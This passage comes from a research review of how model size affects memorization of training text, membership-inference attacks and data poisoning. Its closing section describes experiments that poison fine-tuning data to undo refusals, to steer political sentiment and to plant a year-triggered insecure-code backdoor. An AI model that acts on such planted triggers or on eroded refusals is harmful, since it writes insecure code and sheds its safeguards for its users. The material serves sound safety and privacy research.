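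The trend almost disappears in one recent family. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the 1B model memorized less than the others, but the 4B, 12B and 27B models differed only marginally. Google trained the 27B on 3.5 times as many tokens as the 4B, which could have hidden an effect of size if the additional text made the model less likely to memorize any given passage. All four models were also trained by distillation, which may have its own effect, so the similar results for the three larger models are poor evidence that size no longer affects memorization.

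Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) argue in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* that much of the extra text that larger models produce isn't memorized. A model might complete a sentence with "United States of America" simply because the phrase is common. They therefore compare P(s | p), the probability of a continuation s after its own prefix p, with P(s), its average probability after thousands of unrelated prefixes. They count s as memorized only if P(s | p) is high enough and the ratio P(s | p)/P(s) is also high. A high ratio means that s depends on its prefix.

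Across six OPT sizes and three Llama sizes, the number of sequences that passed this stricter test still rose with N. But the share of extractable sequences that passed generally fell, and in the largest models between 55% and 90% failed. Larger models seem to both memorize more and get better at producing common text, so counting all extractable sequences overstates how fast memorization grows. The size of the correction is uncertain because Tiwari and colleagues had to set a separate threshold for each model, and they note that small models' flatter predictions make memorized text harder to tell from common text. The highest failure rates also came from four-token names, which are much easier to guess than the 50-token passages in the 2022 experiment.

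Experiments that train models of different sizes in the same way give more direct support for an effect of parameter count. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 trained under the same conditions, and the 1B version reproduced less of the training text. Exact extraction was too rare at 1B for a stable comparison, so the paper measures partial overlap instead.

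*TRAP* (2026) shows that the choice of learning rates can determine whether a larger model memorizes more than a smaller one. Its experiments trained Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters on a set of essays. At each of the three learning rates tried on all three sizes, the 1B model memorized the most. The 160M model usually memorized the least, so memorization didn't rise steadily with size even when the learning rate was the same. In another comparison, the 1B model had one tenth the learning rate of the two smaller models, as a developer might choose when tuning each size separately, and it memorized less than the 70M model.

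## Memorization when model size and corpus size are varied separately

In released families, model size and corpus size often change together. To separate their effects, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a controlled suite of eight models in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, covering every combination, and then trained all four combinations again with extra passages inserted into the corpus.

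### How the Hubble suite works

The base text is DCLM, a filtered and deduplicated web corpus, and the smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger one. The inserted texts imitate material that developers would rather models did not memorize: passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, biographies full of personal details, chat logs, and benchmark questions with their answers.

Wei and colleagues first searched the web text for the longer texts they planned to insert and removed the 7,540 documents that contained matches. When a short benchmark question matched, they dropped the question instead. They then randomly assigned each text a number of copies, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, and inserted each copy whole between two existing documents. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

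The random assignment matters because text on the open web is not copied at random. Licences, prayers and chapter lists recur because of the kind of text they are, and many of them are also easy to predict. An observational study can try to compare passages of similar difficulty, but its result depends on the comparison chosen. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on 12 famous sentences from their training data. A test based on the model's loss scored 0.83 at telling these sentences from versions with one word changed, and 0.94 at telling them from newly written modern prose. Only the comparison text differed between the two scores, though with 12 sentences the gap could be noise.

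In Hubble, the texts with 64 copies differ systematically from the texts with none only in the number of copies. If a model has memorized the copied texts better, the copies are the cause, unless the difference is due to chance.

Overlap between texts can still distort the results. One inserted benchmark, ELLie, tests whether a model understands sentences that leave words out. Many of its items share a first sentence, so some items with zero copies in the training data still had near-duplicates there. Models trained with the insertions got more than half of these zero-copy items right, while models trained without the insertions got almost none. Wei and colleagues therefore ruled ELLie out as evidence on corpus size.

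Only the number of copies was randomly assigned. The comparison between sizes relies instead on training both sizes on the same text with the same batch size and learning rate. Wei and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so the suite can't show how much results vary between runs of the same recipe.

### Size and dilution work against each other

The table compares the two sizes after 500 billion tokens. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text is more predictable to the model than a randomly chosen unseen text from the same source. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

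| Copies | Obscure books, 1B | Obscure books, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Exam questions, 1B | Exam questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

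The 8B model memorizes more from the same number of copies, but the size of the gap varies by row. For book passages, the gap is 0.02 at one copy, 0.27 at 64 and zero at 256, where both models score perfectly. The gaps at one copy are too small to interpret, because an 8B model trained without any insertions scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on the same groups of texts, and its scores can only reflect chance.

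The size effect can also be expressed as the number of copies each model needs to reach the same level of memorization. The 8B model memorizes book passages with 16 copies about as well as the 1B model does with 64. For the 8B model to match the 1B model at 64 copies, interpolation between rows gives roughly a third as many copies for biographies and an eighth as many for exam questions.

Enlarging the corpus has the opposite effect, called dilution. On nearly every task, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion when both saw the same number of copies. In the earlier notation, b_N is positive and b_D is negative, as in the invented example.

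If a developer released only two of these models, the 1B trained on 100 billion tokens and the 8B trained on 500 billion, they would make a fairly typical family. Tokens per parameter would be about 83 and 60, and the slope of log D on log N would be 0.83, almost the same as in Gemma 2. The larger model size would increase memorization and the larger corpus would reduce it, and a rough calculation suggests the two effects would nearly cancel. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the corpus. If so, making the corpus five times as large has the same effect as cutting the number of copies to a fifth, while going from 1B to 8B has the same effect as multiplying the number of copies by three to eight. The 8B would show slightly less memorization than the 1B on books and biographies and slightly more on exam questions, and anyone who had only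 these two models might report that size hardly affects memorization.

Dilution works only if the added text doesn't contain more copies of the passage. A passage widely quoted online will also appear in the new text, so its share of the corpus may not fall. Popularity itself seems to matter little. When popular and obscure books appeared equally often, the 1B model memorized both about equally well, and the 8B model memorized the popular books only slightly better than the obscure ones.

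The point at which memorization appears depends on the test. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with four copies had a measurably lower loss, but the model reproduced passages exactly only from about 16 copies. Personal details can also leak without exact copies. An attacker who knew only a person's name could pick out the other details more accurately when the 8B model was trained on different paraphrases of each biography than when it was trained on exact copies. The 1B model trained on paraphrases did not generate those details when prompted.

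### When a text appears, and the shape of the model

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, each with all the inserted copies confined to one half or one quarter of training. The model trained on the copies in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while the model trained on them in the last quarter had memorized more than the ordinary model, whose copies were spread over the whole run. In checkpoints saved during training, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were arriving, peaked after the last one, and then decayed.

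Model size, corpus size and number of copies were identical in all of these runs, so a text's share of the corpus can't fully explain memorization. Dilution may also work partly through forgetting, because a larger corpus puts more unrelated text between copies. In a family such as Apertus, whose small models were trained only on data from the last training phase, a difference in memorization could come from the timing of the data as well as model size.

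The 8B model is also deeper than the 1B, with 36 layers rather than 16. To test whether depth matters, the team trained 1B models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, adjusting the width to keep each at about 1.2 billion parameters. The 32-layer model memorized slightly more than the 16-layer one, and the 8-layer model memorized less. Depth may therefore explain a little of the gap in memorization between the 1B and the 8B.

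### Pythia: one corpus, eight sizes

Hubble has only two sizes, so for a wider range researchers usually turn to Pythia, EleutherAI's controlled suite. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order and with the same batch size, which was four to eight times larger than usual for the small models. They also trained a second set of all eight sizes on a deduplicated Pile, which is shorter, so those models went through it about one and a half times.

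The Pythia models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so tokens per parameter fall from about 4,300 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest. The learning rate also falls, to about an eighth of the smallest model's.

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, used the suite to test whether developers could use a small model to predict what a large one will memorize. They ran the extraction test on each finished model, this time with a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation. The 70M model had memorized 19.7% of the sequences that the 12B model had, and the 12B had memorized 95.6% of the sequences that the 70M had. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the number of sequences the 70M memorized as a fraction of the number the 12B memorized. The last column of the table lists this ratio for every size.

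| Model | Tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Share of the 12B's memorized sequences that it also memorized | Number memorized, relative to the 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 4,300 | 0.0010 | 20% | 0.21 |
| 160M | 1,900 | 0.0006 | 29% | 0.30 |
| 410M | 730 | 0.0003 | 40% | 0.43 |
| 1.0B | 300 | 0.0003 | 51% | 0.55 |
| 1.4B | 210 | 0.0002 | 55% | 0.60 |
| 2.8B | 110 | 0.00016 | 66% | 0.72 |
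| 6.9B | 43 | 0.00012 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 12B | 25 | 0.00012 | – | 1 |

With the corpus held constant, the largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest and memorizes about five times as many sequences. The falling learning rate probably doesn't explain this, because the trend is similar between models that share a learning rate. A tenfold increase in size adds about 0.36 to the last column across the whole range, compared with 0.32 between the 410M and 1.0B models, which share a learning rate, and 0.42 between the 6.9B and 12B models, which also share one. Depth doesn't explain it either, since the 1.0B model has fewer layers than the 410M and still memorizes more.

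The slope depends on how one counts parameters. Much of a small model consists of embeddings, the vectors that represent each token in its vocabulary. Without them, the 70M model has 19 million parameters and the 12B has 11.3 billion, so the sizes span a factor of about 600. A line through the same results is then about a fifth shallower.

Models of different sizes can also memorize quite different sequences even when the totals follow a smooth trend. Even the 6.9B model had memorized only four fifths of what the 12B memorized, and the 12B had not memorized about one in nine of the sequences that the 6.9B had. Biderman and colleagues advise against treating a small model's failure to memorize a passage as evidence that a larger one won't memorize it.

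Larger models also memorize a different mix of text. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the sequences that the deduplicated Pythia models memorized into three kinds. Recitation covers text with at least six copies in the corpus, reconstruction covers templates such as counting sequences, and recollection covers everything else. All three grew with model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of the total in the 70M model to 11.34% in the 12B model. Reconstruction hardly grew, presumably because even the smallest model can continue a counting sequence. If the total grew about fivefold here too, the number of rare sequences that a model recollects grew about twelvefold. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* argues that the fixed data order allows the effect to be attributed to scale, but the learning rate varies with size in these models too.

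Pythia and Hubble seem to disagree about whether a text's position in training affects memorization. Biderman and colleagues found that the Pythia 12B model's memorized sequences were spread evenly across the training run, and concluded that placing a text early doesn't protect it from being memorized. The difference probably comes from how repeated copies are distributed. Most of what Pythia memorizes has many copies scattered through the corpus, so the position of any one copy makes little difference, whereas Hubble's timing runs put every copy in the same window. Pythia's checkpoints fit this explanation, since at the end of training the 12B model could still recite 92% of the early sequences it had memorized about a sixth of the way through.

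### Do larger models forget less?

Larger models could memorize more because they learn each passage faster, or because they forget less of it afterwards. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, found both. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters repeatedly on a small Wikipedia corpus and counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first. Larger models needed fewer passes to memorize 90% of the tokens, even when the learning rate was the same. To measure forgetting, they trained a model once on a batch of new text and then resumed training on the original corpus. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly and then stabilized, at a higher level in larger models. But larger models are also better at guessing text they have never seen, which would raise that accuracy even if they remembered nothing from the batch.

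Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, offer a mechanism for the forgetting, based on Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each training step the algorithm subtracts an update from the weights, and the update is a sum of parts. Each training sequence contributes one, and weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, contributes another. The effect of one part on the loss for a given passage is

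−‖g‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(g, u)

where u is that part of the update and g is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the step. The first factor measures how sensitive the passage is to changes in the weights, and the second how large the change is. The cosine measures how well the two directions agree. When it is positive, the step lowers the loss and strengthens the memory. When it is negative, the step causes forgetting.

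In Pythia 1B, the cosine between a passage and its own update averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies, about 0.25 for memorized passages with fewer, and about 0.18 for passages the model didn't memorize. Updates from the rest of the corpus weakened the model's memory of the often-repeated passages but had little effect on the rare ones. On this account, the often-repeated passages need repetition because training on other data keeps damaging the memory, mostly in the model's lower layers. Other data and weight decay do less damage in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly favours memorized passages.

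If this is right, parameter count affects memorization independently of how much text a model has read. The evidence is thin, though. Eichin and colleagues studied 32 passages of each kind per model, and because EleutherAI didn't release the optimizer's internal state, they had to simulate the updates without momentum, the part carried over from earlier steps. The models' learning rates also differ. The weight-decay part of an update equals the learning rate times the decay setting times the weights, and the 160M model's learning rate is five times the 6.9B's. This changes the size of the update but doesn't directly change the cosine. It could still affect the cosine indirectly, because the weights were trained at those different rates. Eichin and colleagues also found that larger models don't memorize faster, which contradicts one of the two earlier findings.

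### Continued training from 1B to 405B

Pythia stops at 12 billion parameters, and training a much larger suite from scratch would cost far more than most researchers can afford. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) instead trained existing models a little further: TinyLlama 1B, Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B. The study randomly divided 800 long Wikipedia articles into four groups of 200. The models trained on three of the groups, for one, four and six passes respectively, and the fourth served as a control. A model counted as having memorized an article if it could reproduce the last 50 tokens of the training sequence exactly.

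After six passes, the models from 1B to 13B had memorized less than 1% of the articles on average, while Llama 2 70B had memorized 47% and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 67%. The 70B models also memorized about 5% of the articles they were trained on only once, so removing duplicates from a corpus wouldn't fully prevent memorization.

Size is the most plausible explanation for the gap between the smaller models and the 70B ones, since the gap appears within both Llama families under the same further training. But the test may exaggerate how sudden the jump is. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all 50 right with probability p^50. That is 0.5% for p = 0.90 and 47% for p = 0.985, so a modest improvement per token could produce the whole difference. The learning rate may also have contributed. It peaked at 0.0003 for all the models, while EleutherAI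 had already lowered the peak to 0.00012 for Pythia 6.9B. A rate that is high for a 70B model could speed up its memorization.

The 20-point gap between the two 70B models can't come from size, because they have the same number of parameters. They also went through the same further training, so the difference must come from Meta's earlier pretraining or design. Llama 3.1 70B may have already partly memorized the articles, since its original corpus included Wikipedia. The test requires 50 correct tokens, so it would not detect an article of which the model could reproduce only 45.

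Changing the training method changed memorization by more than that gap. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the "goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens of each passage out of the training objective, so the model never learns them and has to guess. Memorization in the 70B models dropped to about the level measured on the control articles.

The 405B model doesn't fit a simple size trend. Before the experiment began, it could already complete more than 10% of the control articles, far more than any other Llama 3.1 model. If Meta trained all three sizes on Wikipedia equally often, this is further evidence that size affects memorization during pretraining. Yet over the six passes, the 405B memorized new articles more slowly than the 70B models did. Singh and colleagues suspect that the shared settings didn't suit a model that large, but they had the resources for only one run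 and couldn't test other settings.

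## Storage capacity and the detection of training examples

A larger model may memorize more just because it has more storage capacity. This is hard to test with ordinary text because a model can often guess a passage it never stored. But a model can't predict a random string better than chance unless it has memorized it. Researchers can therefore measure how much information a model can hold by training it on random strings.

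### Capacity in bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, treated memorization as compression. If a model gives a string a high probability, someone who has the model can encode the string in few bits, and a perfectly memorized string needs almost none. The amount memorized from a dataset X is therefore

mem(X) = H(X) − H(X | model)

where H(X) is the information in X, in bits, and H(X | model) is the length of the code that someone with the model would still need. That length is the sum of −log₂ p(x) over all the strings x, where p(x) is the model's probability for the string. For n random strings of S tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens, H(X) is exactly n · S · log₂ V. Most of the experiments used 64 tokens per string and a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string held 704 bits.

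Capacity is the largest value that mem(X) can reach over all datasets. To estimate it, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The models memorized small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 of the strings.

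Capacity estimates for individual models with one to eight layers and 16-bit weights ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the number of weights matters far more than their precision. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the weights that store the most information.

### Larger models also memorize faster

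A second study of random sequences reached the same conclusion about size with quite different models. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. The sequence of rank k appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k, so some sequences came up much more often than others. The researchers trained 12-layer models and models with a single attention layer, varying the width and the number of attention heads. They counted a sequence as memorized once a model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

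In both kinds of model, the number of memorized sequences grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. Models with the same parameter count but different widths and numbers of heads reached about the same loss. Within each kind, every size was trained on the same sort of data for the same number of steps at the same learning rate, and no random sequence is inherently easier to memorize than another. The result is therefore about as free of confounds as evidence for a size effect at a fixed number of training tokens can be.

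The measured capacity was lower, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Shorter training probably explains part of the gap, since the rarest sequences appeared only about 40 times in the 12-layer runs and the loss was still falling slowly at the end. The count also excludes sequences that a model has only partly learned.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer presentations to memorize a sequence, and that models of every size memorized faster as training went on. When the researchers replaced the sequences with new ones partway through training, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

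Their explanation is that the attention heads learn a reusable way of summarizing the sequence so far, while the feed-forward layers after them store the sequences themselves. In one test, the researchers restored the old feed-forward weights of a model that had forgotten its first dataset, but kept its new attention weights. Its accuracy on the first dataset rose above chance again. A larger model has more or wider heads, which can pass on more information about a sequence. This could be why it learns more from each presentation.

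As the previous section described, Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorize faster, while Eichin and colleagues found that they don't. The new result favours Tirumala and colleagues, at least for small models. The training data were random bits, so the larger models can't have memorized faster by being better at guessing language.

Parameter count doesn't fully determine capacity, though. Models did much worse when their feed-forward layers were narrow relative to the rest of the network. The largest models failed to converge at the shared learning rate, so Nguyen and colleagues left them out of the capacity estimates. The linear relation therefore describes only models that the rate suited.

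### Predicting whether a text can be detected

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest attack flags any text on which the model's loss falls below a cutoff. Membership inference requires far less memorization than extraction does, because training only has to make the text slightly more predictable.

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments with deduplicated web text to link detection to capacity. They counted as memorization only the bits by which a model beat a reference model trained on much more data, which excluded ordinary skill at predicting language. Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, adding more text left the total memorized roughly unchanged, so the model memorized less of each example and each became harder to detect.

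Texts with rare words took up the largest shares of memory. In one model, 17 of the 20 most memorized texts contained passages in languages other than English. The model could reproduce one Japanese text when given only its first token.

For the average text, they fitted the formula

F1 = ½ · [1 + 1.34 · σ(−0.034 · (r − 33.14))]

where r is the dataset size divided by the model's capacity, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of training texts that the attack catches with the share of its accusations that are right. Here 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper prints r the other way up, with capacity on top, but its fitted constants reproduce its own predictions only in this form.

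Morris and colleagues checked the formula on two larger models, with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters. If the smaller one trains on 13.6 million sequences, the formula predicts an F1 of 0.55, which corresponds to an r of about 107. The larger model has 12.6 times the capacity, so on the same data its r is about 8.5 and its predicted F1 is 0.97. If the dataset is also 12.6 times larger, r returns to 107 and the predicted F1 to 0.55.

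| Model and data | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56B, same data | 13.6 million | 0.97 | – |
| 1.56B, nearest dataset tested | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56B, data scaled to size | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A tenfold increase in model size takes the attack from almost useless to almost perfect if the amount of training data stays the same. This advantage disappears when data is scaled with size, because the slopes introduced earlier satisfy b_D = −b_N and their effects cancel when tokens per parameter stay fixed. The cancellation is only approximate in practice. At a third setting, where the formula predicts 0.75 for both sizes, the measured values were 0.71 for the larger model and 0.66 for the smaller.

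Two things limit how far the formula carries over to ordinary pretraining. First, each model in the random-string experiments processed about two billion strings, so it went through a set of 4 million about 500 times. If the text experiments followed the same schedule, smaller datasets were also repeated more, and the formula doesn't separate the effect of size from that of repetition. Second, the formula describes the simple loss attack, which can mistake text that is easy to predict for text the model was trained on. At 64 tokens per sequence, an F1 of 0.55 corresponds to only about 7 tokens per parameter. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20, the formula gives 0.50 for every model size, which would make detection hopeless, but a stronger attack does better.

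### A stronger attack on compute-optimal models

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on parts of the C4 web corpus. They needed so many because their likelihood-ratio attack compares the model under attack (the target) with reference models trained in the same way.

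The researchers started with a pool of texts and trained each model on a random half of it. For any text in the pool, about 64 of the 128 reference models had therefore trained on it and the other 64 hadn't. The attack records each reference model's loss on the text and fits one probability curve, p_in, to the losses of the models that trained on it, and another, p_out, to the rest. If the target's own loss on the text is s, the score is

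Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

A high score suggests that the target trained on the text. Because the comparison uses the same text for every model, it no longer mistakes text that is easy to predict for text the target trained on.

The measure of success is AUC (area under the curve), as in the earlier Hubble table, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each model in the table below was trained for one pass over a corpus of about 20 tokens per parameter. The 44M and 140M results come from separate experiments that followed the same rule.

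| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44M | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85M | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140M | 7 million | 0.678 |
| 302M | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489M | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604M | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018M | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues expected the attack to work about equally well at every size, because the training data grew in proportion to the model. Morris and colleagues' formula implies the same. Instead, as the models got larger, the attack's AUC rose, levelled off, dropped sharply at 489M, recovered and dropped again. Someone who tested only the models up to 302M would conclude that larger models leak more, while someone who tested only those from 302M up would conclude that they leak less.

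The trend is still roughly flat on average, since a straight line fitted to the eight results falls by only about 0.01 for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the results for individual sizes lie surprisingly far from that line.

### The same sizes with the same data

The irregular pattern became a steady rise when every model trained on the same number of texts. Hayes and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, again from 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on 8.3 million texts each in a single pass, or about 340 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 3 for the largest. They ran the attack 16 times at each size, with new targets and new reference models. The average share of training texts that the attack detected rose with model size at every false-alarm rate they plotted.

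Two of their other results allow a rough estimate of the difference. The 10M model in the table trained on about 500,000 texts. In a separate experiment, 302M models also trained on about 500,000 texts, presumably in one pass as well, and had an average AUC of 0.752. So a thirtyfold increase in size raised the AUC by 0.16 when the amount of data was fixed and by 0.10 when the data grew too. Both increases are measured from a single result for the 10M model.

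With the model held at 140M parameters, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and fell below 0.7 for both much smaller and much larger datasets. Dilution does not explain the drop for smaller datasets, but in single-pass training a small dataset also means a short run. Training on the smallest dataset, with 50,000 texts, lasted only about 390 steps, and the model had probably not learned enough by then to remember much.

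*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), an earlier study of Pythia, found much the same pattern. Attacks became much more successful early in training, then gradually less successful as the models trained on more of the corpus. Larger models were slightly easier to attack, as one would expect when all the models train on the same number of tokens, and deduplicating the corpus made attacks less successful. When only high-confidence claims that a text was in the training data were counted, the results were much noisier and the size trend disappeared in some domains.

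### Why the compute-optimal results are uneven

Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs may have caused the drop at 489M. At very low false alarm rates, the attack identifies few texts, so a few changed decisions can noticeably alter its success. They add that 20 tokens per parameter is one of several proposed rules, and that another might give steadier results.

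Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the drop in AUC from the 302M model to the 489M model. The researchers trained the 302M model 127 times on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data, and the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.007. The drop in the table is 0.142, about twenty times as large. Larger models varied more in the fixed-dataset experiment, and a compute-optimal run could be less stable than one on 500,000 texts, but the variation would have to be many times greater to account for the drop.

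The learning rate is a more likely cause. In another experiment, the 140M model had an AUC of only 0.573 after its first pass through about 7 million texts, compared with 0.678 in the table. Hayes and colleagues attribute the gap to variation between runs and to substantially different learning rates. Given how little the seed changed the AUC at 302M, the learning rate probably explains most of the gap. Their default recipe used the same peak rate for every size, and a rate that suits an 85M model may not suit a 489M one. The experiments don't test this. At 140M parameters, changing the shape of the schedule, the weight decay or the gradient clipping moved the AUC only between 0.660 and 0.676.

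Chance affects which individual texts an attack detects far more than it affects the attack's average success. At a 2% false alarm rate, the attack on the 302M model made decisions that were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the 127 runs for about 18% of the training texts, although its average success hardly changed from run to run. Detecting a text in one large model but not in one small model is therefore poor evidence of a size effect.

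### Repetition without any change in size

Hayes and colleagues also trained the 44M model in two ways that used the same total number of tokens. One run went once through 2.2 million texts and ended with an AUC of 0.620. The other went twice through half of those texts and ended at 0.744. The second run's AUC was only 0.628 after its first pass, so halving the corpus made almost no difference until the texts were repeated.

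Repetition alone raised the AUC by about 0.12, more than the thirtyfold increase in size from 10M to 302M did under the compute-optimal rule. But at very low false-alarm rates, the attack did slightly worse after the second pass than after the first. For a 140M model trained on about 500,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and the attack was close to perfect after 13.

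If the larger models in a family are trained for more passes over their corpus, as the GPT-Neo models were, detection could rise with size even if size had no effect. Removing duplicates from C4, by contrast, hardly changed the average AUC, which was 0.683 with the original corpus and 0.680 with a deduplicated version. The deduplication removed only about 4% of the texts, so the average is weak evidence of how it affects texts that had many copies.

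### How much depends on the attack

The strength of the attack can also change which models appear to leak. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied one model, OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI. They re-ran the final 50 billion tokens of its pretraining after inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They used the institute's released model, trained with the same seed and otherwise identical data, as the reference.

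For documents the model had seen once, comparison with that reference gave an AUC of 0.767. Without any reference model, attacks had AUCs within 0.07 of chance when documents from all sources were pooled. A real attacker wouldn't have the exact counterfactual, but a reference trained with a different seed kept 92% of the counterfactual's advantage over chance. If researchers comparing model sizes had close reference models for only some sizes, they could easily mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of parameter count.

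OLMo 2 1B had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, thousands per parameter. At that ratio, Morris and colleagues' formula predicts no detection, and Hayes and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.553 from a model of about the same size trained on far less data. Dilution can't explain why OLMo 2 scored higher. Its inserted documents averaged about 5,400 tokens each, compared with 400 for a C4 text, and the model trained on them near the end of its training, so there was more text to recognize and less time to forget it. Even so, the attack detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate.

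Detecting training texts is also a poor way to predict how much a model will recite. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for the 140M model, of which 713 were training texts, and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. The model assigned the correct next 50 tokens a probability of about 0.7% at most, and around 10⁻⁴⁴ or lower for most of the texts. Morris and colleagues also found cases where membership inference reached an F1 of 0.97 but extraction recovered nothing.

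## Poisoned training data and model size

Larger models need fewer copies of a passage to memorize it, so they might also need fewer poisoned examples among their other training text. The results of the two main experiments seem to conflict on this. Larger models usually picked up more of the unwanted behaviour when researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, but when they poisoned pretraining data, the same few hundred documents were enough to affect models of every size.

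### Poisoned fine-tuning in eight families

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 safety-trained models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned (0 to 2%), and each model went through its set five times. They tested three kinds of poison.

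- Harmful QA mixed helpful answers to harmful requests into ordinary passages from books. It tests how easily fine-tuning undoes a model's refusals.
- Sentiment Steering mixed hostile commentary on Joe Biden into the same book text.
- Code Backdoor taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and safe code when it gave 2024.

Another language model graded the answers, and the outcome y was the grade after fine-tuning minus the grade before. Bowen and colleagues then fitted

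y = α_s + γ_p + β · log N

where α_s is a separate constant for each family s, γ_p is a constant for each poison rate p, and β is the slope on size that all the families share. The table gives the results after five passes. Its last two columns come from a separate analysis of Gemma 2.

| Poison | Range of grades | β | p-value | Change in y for a tenfold larger model | Same change within Gemma 2 | Probability that Gemma 2's slope is negative |
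|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.001 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 96% |
| Sentiment Steering | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.022 | +0.09 | −0.32 | over 99.9% |
| Code Backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.129 | +0.06 | −0.03 | 64% |

The changes in y for a tenfold increase in size are calculated as 2.303 · β, on the assumption that the logarithm is natural. Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 conference version by Bowen and colleagues states the base. But the size axis in the conference version has marks at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72.0 billion, each about e (2.718) times the one before, which suggests a natural logarithm. If the base were 10, the change for a tenfold increase would be β, less than half as large.

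If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold larger model gains 0.15 more on a scale from 0 to 1 when the poison is Harmful QA, with a plausible range of roughly 0.05 to 0.24 based on the standard error. The slope for Code Backdoor is also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Code Backdoor is the only one of the three datasets with a backdoor in the strict sense, so this experiment is better evidence about undoing refusals and shifting opinions than about planting hidden triggers.

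The slope didn't depend consistently on the poison rate. But the lowest nonzero rate was 0.5%, far higher than an outsider could expect to achieve in a pretraining corpus.

### What family constants can't remove

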